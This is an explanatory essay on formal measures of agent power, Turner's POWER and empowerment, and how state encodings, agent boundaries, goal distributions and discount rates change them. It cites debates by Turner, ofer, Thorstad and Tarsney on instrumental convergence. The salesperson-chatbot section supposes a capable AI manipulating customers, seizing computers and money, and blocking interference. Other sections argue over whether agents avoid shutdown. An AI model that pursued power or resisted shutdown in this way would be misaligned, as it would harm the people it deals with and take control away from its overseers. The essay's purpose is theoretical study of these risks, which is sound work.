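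The disagreement is partly about goals. Turner points out that a goal from the original game, carried over to the tree, does not depend on the blog's contents. Under goals like that, the dead end has POWER 1/2 and the fork 2/3, as before. The two tie only if goals may depend on the blog's contents, and such goals are easy to write in a world with a log. A reward function could give 1 if the log begins with a chosen sequence of actions and 0 otherwise, which makes that sequence optimal. Making a chosen sequence optimal is harder without a log, and Turner challenges ofer to write a Pac-Man reward, based on the screen alone, that makes a patient player begin by circling the level counterclockwise.

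The state encoding therefore determines which goals anyone can express, and Turner thinks the theory should reflect this. ofer finds it implausible that a log, a tiny part of the world, could make such a difference. He had said at the outset that POWER needs a well-chosen distribution of goals, and choosing one has its own difficulties.

Turner's definition of a state also weakens the example of the unread blog. If a state is what the policy takes in, then a modeller who adds the blog to the state is claiming that the agent reads it, and the seven-state tree is the wrong MDP for an agent that never sees the blog. The objection would then apply only to agents that see a record of what they have done, but such agents are not unusual.

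### The salesperson chatbot

ofer's next example is an agent of this kind. A chatbot trained by reinforcement learning does the work of a salesperson, and each episode is one conversation with a customer. The state is all the text that either side has written so far. If the chatbot can go on adding messages after the customer has closed the browser window, nothing that happens ever takes an option away from it. The state graph is a regular tree, and under independent rewards no message leads to more POWER than another.

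Turner accepted this and saw no problem with it. In that MDP, optimal policies have no particular tendencies. But ofer thought that something had gone wrong. A capable enough chatbot might manipulate the customer, take control of computers and money, and stop anyone from interfering, to increase its sales. This behaviour fits the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources.

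Turner argues that ofer had switched MDPs halfway through. In the text MDP, the state contains no bank accounts, and nobody can shut the agent down for writing something strange. A model that included the wider world would have states for those things, and its POWER scores would differ.

ofer then proposed a state that lists the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, with the agent's text appearing in it by magic at each step. If no two sequences of messages ever lead to the same arrangement of atoms, the graph is still a regular tree. Turner agreed and held to his conclusion. However rich the world is, nothing in it can widen or narrow the agent's ability to write, so the model has the same structure as one in which the agent fills numbered slots with text. A particular goal, such as maximising the customer's payments, might well reward taking over the world. But instrumental convergence,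 as Turner understands it, is about most goals, and in this model most goals don't favour any one kind of message.

The two agree on how POWER behaves here but disagree about whether it captures what people fear from a capable salesperson. The interface view relies only on their agreement about POWER. When the state includes atoms, the agent can write messages that empty a customer's bank account, but under independent rewards those messages give it no more POWER than harmless ones. One message would have an advantage over another in a model where other people can cut off the agent's channel for writing, or where different messages can lead to the same state.

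### Whether choosing an interface is subjective

Adam Shimi commented that he agreed with Turner's conclusion but not with the reasons for it. The world largely determines the MDP once someone has fixed the interface, but in his view this only moves the subjective step to the choice of interface. His example is a Pac-Man with three states: the start, the ghost, and "live happily ever after". Each move from the start leads to a different permanent state. Both permanent states have POWER 1/2, and avoiding the ghost is optimal for only half of the goals.

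Shimi suggests that practical needs narrow the choice of encoding. Designers want few states and actions, to keep the model simple and readable, but enough for the agent to perform well. These requirements rule out both his three-state game, which is too simple for good performance, and ofer's blog, which is too complex. He doubts that there is one true encoding between these extremes, but he expects the acceptable ones to be similar enough to give much the same predictions about power-seeking.

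Turner denies that this is subjective, because the interface depends on the architecture that people actually build, which is an empirical question. Shimi had also worried that testing a claim like the 5-googolplex one would require running optimal agents, which could be dangerous. Turner answers that the dynamics and the encodings are enough to settle such a claim without running anything.

Each view is right about a different question. The POWER of a state is an objective fact about an agent with a given interface, even though somebody chose the interface. Similarly, an architect decides how big a kitchen will be, but anyone with a tape measure can then find its area.

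This defence works less well for agents that don't exist yet, which are part of the reason Turner and colleagues want the theory. There is no encoding to inspect, so Turner proposes considering the encodings that people might supply, fixing a goal distribution for each, and seeing what the theorems predict. He calls it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference to the predictions, but says he isn't yet claiming it.

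The examples give some reason to doubt that simplicity excludes the action log. A chatbot that reads the conversation so far has a log of its own messages in its input, because it needs them to reply coherently. The regular tree therefore isn't merely something a critic could contrive, though whether the log produces ties depends on the rest of the model, especially on whether anyone can end the conversation.

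### Duplicate actions and new ones

The other half of the interface is the list of actions, and a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a higher score. Turner and colleagues call two actions *equivalent* at a state if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Suppose an engineer gives the corridor robot a second "right" button, wired to the same motor. The new button allows no new way of spending time in the corridor, so POWER stays the same. It produces no new sensor readings either, so empowerment doesn't change.

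The same goes for a button that flips a coin to move the robot left or right, if the robot could already make either move. For any goal, the coin flip is worth the average of the two moves, which is never more than the better one. The button also doesn't help the robot send a signal through the channel, because its outcomes are a mix of ones the robot could already produce separately. A list of actions can therefore grow without limit without changing either score.

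Adding an action that leads to a new state can raise both POWER and empowerment. Suppose an agent is in a dead end, and someone cuts a door to a second room. The agent can now stay in either room or move between them. If each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the agent's POWER rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Its one-step empowerment rises from 0 bits to 1.

Other actions only let the agent reach the same places faster. If the robot starts in the westernmost of its five squares, on a dry floor, and gains the ability to jump two squares at a time, it can reach three squares in one step instead of two, so its one-step empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 1.58. Over four steps it can reach all five squares with or without the jump, so its empowerment stays at about 2.32 bits. The jump also raises its POWER, because the robot collects the reward in a distant square sooner,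 but this gain shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

Adding an action while keeping everything else the same never lowers either score, because each formula takes a maximum and the old choices are still available. But whether an action is new or a duplicate depends on the state encoding. In the dead end of the two-move game, "left" and "right" are equivalent unless the state includes the blog. If it does, they are different actions, and the dead end has as much POWER as the fork. It is therefore impossible to count an agent's real options before choosing a description of the world.

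### Sensors and actuators as a body

Empowerment researchers treat dependence on the interface as part of the concept. Salge and colleagues write that an agent's actual empowerment depends on both the world around it and its embodiment, meaning the sensors and actuators through which it interacts with the world. They say that software without a body needs a clear interface with the world as a substitute before anyone can compute the measure.

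In the standard maze, the agent's sensor reports only its location. This choice is reasonable, but the results depend heavily on it. The table compares the same five-step journeys with four different sensors, starting from the middle of an open floor and from the closed end of an east-west corridor one square wide. In the second row, the squares are colored like a chessboard.

| What the sensor reports | Open floor | End of the corridor |
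|---|---|---|
| The row (how far north or south) | 3.5 bits | 0 bits |
| The colour of the square | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The location | 5.9 bits | 2.6 bits |
| Every action taken so far | 11.6 bits | 11.6 bits |

The open floor and the corridor have the same empowerment with the colour sensor because the agent perceives too little to distinguish them. They also have the same empowerment with the action log, because the agent then perceives even its attempts to walk into a wall. The log affects empowerment in the same way that the blog affects POWER. The maze is a good illustration because the location sensor separates the two places, but anyone who thinks that open floor plainly gives more freedom than a corridor has already chosen a sensor that registers position.

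A sensor that reports only location also misses the agent's effects on the rest of the world. Suppose the maze agent carries a lamp and has a sixth action that switches it on or off. With the location sensor, using the switch looks the same as standing still, so the open-floor score stays at 5.9 bits. If the sensor also reports whether the lamp is on, the agent can finish on any of 61 squares with the lamp off, or any of 41 with it on, since using the switch takes one of its five steps. That makes 102 sensor states, or about 6.7 bits.

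The interface view has its own replacement test, which keeps the sensors and actuators and replaces the world behind them. If engineers swap the maze for a simulation that returns the same location reading after every sequence of moves, the agent's empowerment stays the same, because the formula depends only on the channel from actions to sensor readings. POWER also stays the same if the simulation keeps the same states and transition probabilities.

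*The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (2016) makes a related idea precise. "Umwelt" is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as an organism experiences it, and the paper uses it for the events accessible to the agent. An outside observer can distinguish more events than these. The paper proves that, under some technical assumptions, the dynamics of the whole world can be simplified without changing the process inside the agent. The simplified dynamics can serve as a minimal model of the world for that agent.

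A defender of the environment view can accept all this. In an MDP, "the environment" means the way the world responds to a given body, so a simulated maze with the same responses offers the same things. The two views disagree only when the body changes and everything outside it stays the same. Empowerment researchers make this comparison. Salge and colleagues describe a hypothesis that natural evolution increases organisms' empowerment, and they propose asking whether a new sensor or actuator has raised it. They give the example of fish that live in permanent darkness, where eyes are of little use but hearing could help, especially if the animal makes sounds and listens for the echoes. The darkness is the same for every fish, so any differences in empowerment come from their bodies.

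### The boundary between agent and environment

All of this assumes that it is clear where the agent ends, but the formalism in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* does little to settle that. It describes an interface by two finite sets, one of actions and one of observations. An agent produces actions in response to observations, and an environment produces observations in response to actions, so swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. For example, a thermostat receives temperatures and sends out heating commands while the room does the reverse, and nothing in the formalism makes the thermostat, rather than the room, the agent.

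Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, a set of commitments that somebody has to make first. One commitment is where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. In an example they take from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which can count as part of what acts and observes or as an object in the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.

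A robot's arm raises the same problem. Suppose a robot sits in front of a cup bolted to a table, and its arm is either up or down. If the agent is only the control computer, the arm is part of its environment. There are then two states, and the computer can switch between them or stay in either, so under uniform rewards its POWER is 2/3 and its empowerment is 1 bit. If the arm is part of the agent and the state describes only what is outside the agent, there is one state, because the cup never moves. POWER is then 1/2 and empowerment is 0 bits.

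The boundary also determines which faults lower the score. Suppose the corridor robot is two squares from the eastern end, γ is 0.9, and one move in ten fails, leaving the robot where it was. If no moves failed, its attainable utility for being at that end would be 8.1. If the failures come from a slippery floor or a faulty motor outside the boundary, they are part of the transition probabilities, and the figure drops to about 7.9. If they come from a bug in the control software inside the boundary, the figure stays at 8.1, because the maximum ranges over all policies, including those of software without the bug. If the engineers redrew the boundary around the whole machine, a motor fault would no longer lower the score, although the robot's moves would fail just as often.

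Abel and colleagues report an example from the reinforcement learning researcher Nan Jiang that places the agent's boundary inside its own software. A learning algorithm processes its observations with a neural network. The boundary could enclose all the network's layers and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers. With the narrower boundary, the early layers are part of the environment and their output is the state. If those layers discard something useful, no policy for the last layers can recover it, and the optimal value may fall. Jiang shows that several important quantities, including the optimal policy, can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

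One reply is that the scores in these examples belong to different systems. The computer alone and the computer with its arm can differ in POWER without contradiction, just as a car and its engine can differ in weight. Abel and colleagues accept that it is natural to say a different boundary gives a different agent. But their broader argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone, since they claim that the other conditions for agency, such as having a goal, are also relative to a frame. They describe the argument as purely philosophical, without a formal definition of a frame or a proof.

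The reply works well for comparing scores, but it is harder to apply to an agent that changes during the period being studied. Suppose the robot picks up a stick that lets it reach a switch. If the stick is part of the environment, holding it is a state with more POWER than not holding it, and picking it up counts as seeking power. If the stick becomes part of the robot, a new agent with a longer reach has replaced the old one, and the original MDP has no state that records the gain. The modeller can describe the robot as gaining power only by keeping the boundary where it was before the robot picked up the stick.

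## Goals and horizons chosen by the person measuring

Where a modeller draws the agent's boundary determines which world the formulas describe. Even once the boundary, states and actions are fixed, calculating POWER requires a goal distribution and a discount rate, and calculating empowerment requires a number of steps. The person measuring has to choose these inputs, because neither the layout of the world nor the agent's planning skill determines them. The choice can reverse the results.

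### Which goals to average over

Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the goal distribution. Suppose the distribution in their small environment puts all its weight on one goal, which gives a reward of 1 at the dead end and 0 everywhere else. An agent in the dead end collects 1 at every step, so the dead end has a POWER of 1, the highest possible score. The left and right states have a POWER of 0, because an agent in either one can never reach the dead end.

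Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a problem with averaging over goals after a June 2020 talk by Turner, who posts there as TurnTrout. The average requires a measure that sets how much each goal counts, and it seemed to Habryka that power appeared only under a very specific measure. If the average covered only the goals of strange agents that like being unable to do things, those agents would care only about shutting themselves off.

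Turner answered that in a world with finitely many states one can use the *maximum-entropy* distribution over reward functions, which assumes the least about the goal, or at least draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum-entropy distribution draws each state's reward independently and uniformly, as most of the examples so far have done. Turner thought this would "recover the normal notion of power". He limited his answer to finite MDPs and wondered what the maximum-entropy distribution over all utility functions would even be.

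The maximum-entropy distribution treats all states alike, which rules out the distribution that favours the dead end, but it still depends on which rewards the evaluator allows. If a reward can only be 0 or 1, each state gets either value with equal probability. The right state's POWER is then 3/4 instead of 2/3, while the dead end's is still 1/2. The right state ranks higher in both cases, but for some other pairs of states the order would change.

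### Counting permutations

Turner's other answer, which he and his colleagues develop in the paper, avoids settling on one distribution. They start from any bounded distribution and consider every version of it that results from shuffling which states get which rewards, a set they call the distribution's *orbit*. They then compare two states by counting the versions in which each has more POWER than the other. One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if its count is at least as high as the other's, whatever bounded distribution they start from.

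In a three-state example, an agent in a locked closet can only stay there, while an agent in the red room or the blue room can stay or cross to the other. Suppose an evaluator thinks the agent's goal is to be in one particular place, and gives the closet probability 0.7, the red room 0.2 and the blue room 0.1. The closet's POWER is then 0.7. The red room's is 0.3, because an agent there can be in whichever room the goal rewards from the next step onward. There are six ways to assign the three probabilities to the three places.

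| Closet | Red room | Blue room | POWER of the closet | POWER of the red room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The red room scores higher in four versions and lower in two. If the evaluator had been certain that the goal was the closet, the orbit would have three versions, and the red room would score higher in two of them. If the evaluator had used independent uniform rewards, shuffling would change nothing, so the orbit would have one version, in which the red room would score 2/3 against 1/2.

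The count therefore ranks the red room above the closet without anyone having to defend the figure of 0.7. But it weights every shuffle equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some versions may be likelier than others. An evaluator with good evidence for the 0.7 has no reason to care about the four shuffles that favor the red room, because those distributions contradict the evidence. Habryka's question then becomes how to weight the shuffles. Turner and colleagues also concede that designers of AI systems usually try to specify a good reward function, though they suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

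The count also compares only two states at a time. Most versions may put the dead end below the left state, and most may put the left state below the right state, without most versions putting all three in that order.

### What the count says about real agents

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives two readings of the claim about "most" distributions. On the internal reading, the claim is about one agent with fixed beliefs about reward. The agent maximises expected reward under those beliefs, which already include all its uncertainty, so the shuffled versions don't affect what it does. On the external reading, the claim is that designers or training environments could easily have given the agent a shuffled goal instead. The count would then be relevant, but Thorstad says this reading assumes that people have little ability to shape an agent's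 goals, an assumption that needs an argument.

In one of his examples, an agent can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to these acts, and 18 of them rank another act above helping. It doesn't follow that an agent with even a moderate sense of right and wrong is likely to harm her.

His other example changes the environment by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. The states inside could be harmless, such as counting sheep. Turner's reply about the Pac-Man ghost doesn't work here, because the agent's own moves determine which dream it has.

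Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. They could say that a sophisticated agent would realise that the dreams are much alike and value them similarly, but then they would give up counting states, which was how they concluded that agents avoid shutdown. Or they could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case people could deal with the threat by telling agents about Dreamland.

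Suppose Dreamland has 99 states. With independent uniform rewards its POWER is 0.99, well above the red room's 2/3. If all the dreams share a single reward, its POWER is 1/2, the same as the closet's. The dynamics are the same in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from the evaluator's view of which differences between states could matter to anyone. A score of 0.99 isn't absurd for an agent that might care which dream it has. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) avoids identifying goals with single states, partly because such a set of goals wouldn't behave well when a modeller describes the world in finer detail.

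Thorstad's main target is the argument that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* he distinguishes the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He adds that an agent could seek power, in Turner and colleagues' sense, by shutting itself down, if it regarded shutdown as best. This is the same case as the dead end with a POWER of 1. These objections are strong against using the count to predict what AI systems will do. They are weaker against POWER as a score for places, which makes no such prediction, but they leave it without a default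 set of goals.

### Positions that no ranking settles

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how far positions can be ranked by power when the evaluator assumes almost nothing about goals. His agents maximise expected utility as they move through a decision tree to one of a finite number of outcomes. He draws the utility function at random from a distribution that must stay the same when any two outcomes swap utilities, must not rule out any region of possible utility functions, and must give zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. A position's power depends on its set of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about from there.

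Some rankings follow from this. If one position offers every lottery that another does and others too, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. With a little idealisation, survival ranks above death, because an agent that survives could do nothing and so get the same lottery that death would give it.

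But many pairs of positions aren't related in this way. Tarsney's counterexample compares a veto with a boost when there are three outcomes. An agent with the veto rules out one outcome and gets each of the other two with probability 1/2. An agent with the boost picks one outcome to have probability 3/5, and the other two have 1/5 each. An easy-to-please agent, with utility 1 for two outcomes and 0 for the third, gets 1 from the veto and only 4/5 from the boost. A hard-to-please agent, with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the others, gets 1/2 from the veto and 3/5 from the boost. Which position a random agent is more likely to prefer depends on which type is more common, and the three conditions don't determine that. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can reliably match what random agents are likely to choose.

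POWER is a number, so it always produces a ranking. Suppose each outcome independently has a reward of 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and the agent is so patient that only the outcome counts. The veto then has more POWER than the boost if q is above 1/3 and less if q is below 1/3. These distributions all treat the three outcomes alike, so neither of Turner's answers rules any of them out, with the exception of the maximum-entropy rule. That rule picks q = 1/2 and so favours the veto, but only by assuming that an agent has an even chance of liking each outcome.

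Tarsney also considers a score that averages, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent can give to that set. This score has a goal distribution built into it, though it doesn't seem to involve goals, because choosing a set of outcomes at random is the same as tossing a fair coin for each outcome's reward. The veto therefore scores 0.6875 and the boost 0.65, exactly their POWER scores at q = 1/2.

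Tarsney concludes that a notion of power worked out from first principles, without information about how agents come by their goals, will either fail to rank some positions or fail to predict choices. He makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected-utility maximiser would find it at least as good as any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. These failures matter more in a world where nobody can hope to come close to absolute power.

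One response is to leave some states unranked. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, ranks one state above another only if every pattern of discounted future visits available from the second is also available from the first. This is equivalent to the first state having at least as high an optimal value for every possible goal. He treats POWER and empowerment as ways of turning this partial order into a number. The two measures can disagree only about pairs of states that the order leaves unranked.

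The order very often fails to rank two states. Oberman counts the present moment among the visits, so a goal that rewards only being in a particular state is always best achieved from that state, and no two different states of the same MDP can be ranked. If the present moment is left out, as in POWER, the start of the small environment ranks above the dead end, because the agent can enter the dead end on its next move. The left and right states remain unranked. The order is more useful for comparing the same state before and after a change in what the agent can do there, such as cutting a door in a wall. Oberman uses it this way to compare a person's position at different levels of reliance on an adviser.

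Even when evaluators agree on the set of goals, they must choose how to combine the results for each goal into one score. POWER takes a plain average. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that reliability should count for more, so that moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. A person who is certain to achieve one of two goals and can't achieve the other would then have more power than someone with an even chance at each, whereas a plain average gives both 1/2.

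### The number of steps

Empowerment doesn't require a goal distribution, but it does require a number of steps, n, and Turner and colleagues object that the choice is arbitrary. Their first counterexample is a state whose empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even. A hub with two side rooms has this property if the agent must enter one of the rooms from the hub and then return immediately. An odd number of steps after leaving the hub, the agent could be in either room, so the hub's empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number, it can only be in the hub, so the empowerment is 0 bits. The hub's empowerment keeps alternating as n grows, whereas its POWER, with independent uniform rewards, approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

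Their other counterexample compares two states, in different environments, that have the same empowerment at every horizon n. From each state, the agent passes through a black state on its way to a red one. Its choice of black state limits which red state it can reach in the first environment but not in the second. In the simplest version, each environment has two black states and two red ones, and the agent stays in the red state it reaches. Both starting states then have 1 bit of empowerment at every horizon, because the agent could be in either black state after one step and in either red state after that.

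Suppose a goal rewards the left black state and the right red state. The agent with separate choices can collect both rewards, but the agent with linked choices has to give one up. POWER reflects this difference. With independent uniform rewards and γ at 1/2, it is about 0.67 for the state with separate choices and 0.62 for the state with linked choices.

Turner and colleagues suggest fixing both cases by measuring empowerment over whole trajectories under *stationary* policies, which always do the same thing in the same state. The linked choices then allow two trajectories, or 1 bit of empowerment, and the separate choices allow four, or 2 bits. The hub has 1 bit at every n, because a stationary policy enters the same room each time.

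Restricting the measure to stationary policies also removes most of the arbitrariness in n. In a finite deterministic world, the number of distinct trajectories under such policies stops growing once n reaches the number of states, so the evaluator only has to choose an n at least that large. The left state has two of these trajectories and the right state has three, matching the ways of spending time over which POWER takes its maximum. But the repaired measure gives a difference in the distant future the same weight as a difference on the next step, so it cannot represent impatience.

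POWER also has a horizon. Oberman says the discount rate γ sets an effective horizon on the order of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 2 steps when γ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. An agent might stand in a lobby with four doors and a passage that leads in one step to a hall with sixteen doors. Each door opens onto a room that the agent can never leave.

| Position | Empowerment, n = 1 | Empowerment, n = 2 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ = 0.9 |
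|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Passage | 0 bits | 4 bits | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The lobby scores higher on a short horizon and the passage on a long one, and for POWER the order changes at γ = 0.68. The objection that n is arbitrary therefore also applies to γ, unless something other than the evaluator's preference determines γ.

### Whose patience the discount rate represents

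Turner and colleagues object that empowerment's horizon fails to account for "the agent's discount rate". On this reading, γ describes how patient the agent is, and POWER fails the replacement test. If an agent with γ at 0.9 replaces one with γ at 0.5 in the passage, with the same controls, the score rises from 0.72 to 0.90.

A defender of the environment view can reply that patience is one of an agent's preferences and separate from its planning ability. POWER would then measure what an environment offers to agents with a given level of patience, regardless of their skill. But the formula averages over goals while holding patience fixed, even though an agent's patience can vary with the goal. If patience is a preference, an evaluator who doesn't know the agent's goals presumably doesn't know its patience either, and has the same reason to average over both.

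On the other reading, the person measuring chooses γ. This fits the main part of the paper, where Turner and colleagues treat γ as a variable and prove their result about copies for every value from 0 to 1. Replacing the agent then has no effect on the score, so POWER still describes the environment, but each state has a curve over γ instead of a single number. The lobby's curve is flat at 0.80, while the passage's rises from 0.5 to about 0.94, so which of the two scores higher depends on the γ the evaluator chooses. Two evaluators who report different scores for the passage may both be right. When one state contains a copy of another's options, however, the vote favours it at every γ.

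The evaluator's choice of γ also limits how much POWER can differ between nearby states. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, the POWER of two squares ten steps apart in a maze can therefore differ by at most 0.1, however different their surroundings are.

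The discount rate can reflect the chance that an agent's activity will end, rather than anyone's patience. If the activity has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step, an agent that doesn't discount expects the same total reward as an agent that discounts by γ and whose activity never ends. A robot whose battery has a one in ten chance of failing for good after each step has a γ of 0.9, and an engineer could find that figure by testing batteries. Whether γ is then a fact about the environment or about the robot depends on whether the battery counts as part of the robot.

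## Putting the agent's own planning into POWER

A different discount rate or goal distribution can reverse a ranking by POWER, but the agent's skill has no effect on the score. Turner came to think that this gives the wrong answer in some cases. In his June 2020 talk as TurnTrout, he asked his listeners to imagine standing in front of a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Measured by average optimal value, a person there probably still has a lot of power. Human brains aren't secure systems, he reasoned, so some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate anyone who saw it. A person following an optimal policy would start with those twitches and then pursue their goal, whatever it was.

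One commenter on the transcript thought such twitches exist and pointed to epilepsy, while another found the idea plausible but hesitated to call it probable. The argument only requires that they be possible. Suppose that being shot leads to a single ending, that the right twitches would open up 99 others, and that the prisoner is very patient. With independent uniform rewards, the prisoner's POWER is the expected value of the best of 100 draws, about 0.99. If no such twitches exist, it is 1/2, the same as at any dead end. Nobody knows which figure is correct, but the prisoner's prospects are equally bad either way.

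### Options that nobody can find

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues make the same point with a lottery. There is a policy under which the reader picks a winning ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery.

The example depends on how the modeller treats luck. Suppose a shop sells a million scratch cards and one of them wins. The winning card is already on the shelf, so the policy "buy that card" always wins. For a goal that rewards only winning, the optimal value is therefore as high as if the buyer could see through the foil, even though a real buyer has one chance in a million. If the organisers instead draw the winner at random after the sale, and the model includes that randomness, every policy has the same tiny chance and the optimal value is low. POWER therefore overrates the buyer only when the buyer's own choice could secure the prize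 and the buyer can't know which choice that is.

Limited computation is an obstacle as well as ignorance. A chess player knows all the rules, but working out the best move in every position takes more computation than any player has. Turner and colleagues write that humans and other bounded agents generally can't compute optimal policies for arbitrary objectives, which applies to both the chess player and the buyer.

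A defender of the environment view can say that the high scores are correct. If the soldiers' brains have a fatal weakness, that is a fact about the prisoner's surroundings, and a much cleverer prisoner could exploit it. This is a good reason to keep the ordinary measure for agents whose abilities nobody can bound in advance, but it doesn't help determine how much power this prisoner has. Turner said in the talk that, without some correction, he would have to concede that people's sense of being powerful is wholly subjective. He thought this sense tracked something real, namely how well people could achieve many goals with the policies "cognitively accessible" to them.

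### A function from goals to policies

Turner proposed picturing the agent as a learning algorithm that takes in a history of observations and a goal, and produces a policy for pursuing that goal. Its power in a situation is its average ability to achieve different goals there. He thought this would also make sense of power in a universe where everyone will in fact take only one course of action. On this view, saying that a person could have done something else means that the same algorithm would have produced something else if given another goal.

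The appendix turns this into a definition. A function called *pol* takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, which Turner and colleagues describe informally as the best one the agent knows about. If V(s, R, pol) stands for the discounted reward that the agent can expect when it starts at s and follows the policy that pol returns for R, then:

Suboptimal POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(s, R, pol) − R(s)]

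The formula for suboptimal POWER differs from the formula for POWER only in V. If pol returns an optimal policy for every goal, the two scores are equal. Otherwise, suboptimal POWER cannot exceed POWER, because no policy earns more than an optimal one.

Suboptimal POWER is designed to fail the replacement test. When the goal rewards only the easternmost square, the corridor robot two squares away has a POWER of 0.9 even if it always waits. Its suboptimal POWER is 0 if it always waits and 0.9 if it walks to the end.

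The change also removes an oddity from games, where two beginners at chess both have the power to win. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, remarked to Turner in a 2021 interview that everyone is really powerful as long as everyone is really bad. If each player's score instead uses the strategy they would follow, the scores are the rewards the players can expect, which add up to the available total in a constant-sum game. In matching pennies, when Anna always plays tails against Ben's heads, her suboptimal POWER is 0, while her POWER is 1.

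POWER measures ability only because it averages over goals that the agent doesn't have. Someone who could win at chess but prefers to let a child win still has a pol that returns winning play for the goal of winning. For a player with only one possible goal, POWER is just a forecast of the result.

### A case where the ranking reverses

Turner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small environment in which the agent moves twice. From the start, half of its actions lead to a left state and half to a right state. In the left state, half of its actions lead to ending A and half to ending B. In the right state, one action leads to ending C, one to ending D, and the rest to ending E. The agent stays in whichever ending it reaches.

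There are 10^(10^10) actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. An agent that starts with no knowledge and tries actions at random will soon reach A, B and E, but it has practically no chance of ever finding the one action that leads to C or the one that leads to D. Trying a billion actions a second for the age of the universe would cover fewer than 10^27 of them.

At γ = 1, only the ending matters. With independent uniform rewards, an agent that can choose among N endings gets an average reward of N/(N + 1). The table compares an agent that acts at random, one that knows everything except how to reach C and D, and one that always acts optimally.

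| Agent | Start | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Doesn't know how to reach C or D | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Optimal | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The random agent gets 1/2 everywhere because its behaviour doesn't depend on its goal, so whichever ending it reaches has an average reward of 1/2. At the start, the partly informed agent can pick the best of A, B and E, and the optimal agent can pick the best of all five.

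The ranking of the two middle states reverses between the last two rows. The optimal agent can choose among three endings on the right and two on the left, so the right state scores higher. The partly informed agent can choose between A and B on the left, but on the right it knows only how to reach E.

The count over shuffled goals also reverses. Of the five goals that reward a single ending, three favour the right state and two favour the left for the optimal agent. For the partly informed agent, A and B favour the left, E favours the right, and C and D tie because the agent scores 0 for them in both states.

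From the start, the optimal agent goes right for three-fifths of goals, but the partly informed agent does so for only one-third. An observer who used ordinary POWER would conclude that the partly informed agent usually moves away from power, although by the agent's own score it usually moves towards power.

Turner and colleagues conclude that a bounded agent can gain power either by moving to a state where its suboptimal POWER is higher or by improving pol. An agent that stays at the start and studies the environment raises its suboptimal POWER from 1/2 to 3/4, and would reach 5/6 if it learned the two missing actions.

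In a smaller version with 100 actions in each state, C and D still have one action each and E has the other 98. If the agent uses only actions it has tried, then after trying 10 different actions at random in the right state, it scores about 0.53 there on average. After 50 tries it averages about 0.65. Its average score in the right state overtakes the left state's after 59 tries and reaches 3/4 only after all 100. Which state gives the agent more power therefore depends on how many actions it can try.

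### When extra options lower the score

Adding an action can never lower ordinary POWER, but it can lower suboptimal POWER.

An agent might face a control panel with two buttons, each opening a different room where it will stay. It has time to test two buttons before it learns its goal, and afterwards it presses only buttons it has tested. With two buttons it learns how to reach both rooms, so it scores 2/3 if it is very patient. If engineers add 98 buttons that all open a third room, POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4 because there are now three rooms to choose from. But two buttons picked at random from the 100 open different rooms only about 4% of the time, so the agent's own score falls to about 0.51.

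The third room isn't necessary. If the 98 new buttons all open the first room, they duplicate an existing button, and POWER stays at 2/3. But the agent now finds the second room only 2% of the time, so its score drops to about 0.50. A long list of duplicates is an obstacle for an agent that has to search, so putting the planner into the formula makes the score depend more on the interface.

The loss comes from how the new buttons affect the search. An agent that had already learned what the two original buttons do could ignore the other 98 and still score 2/3.

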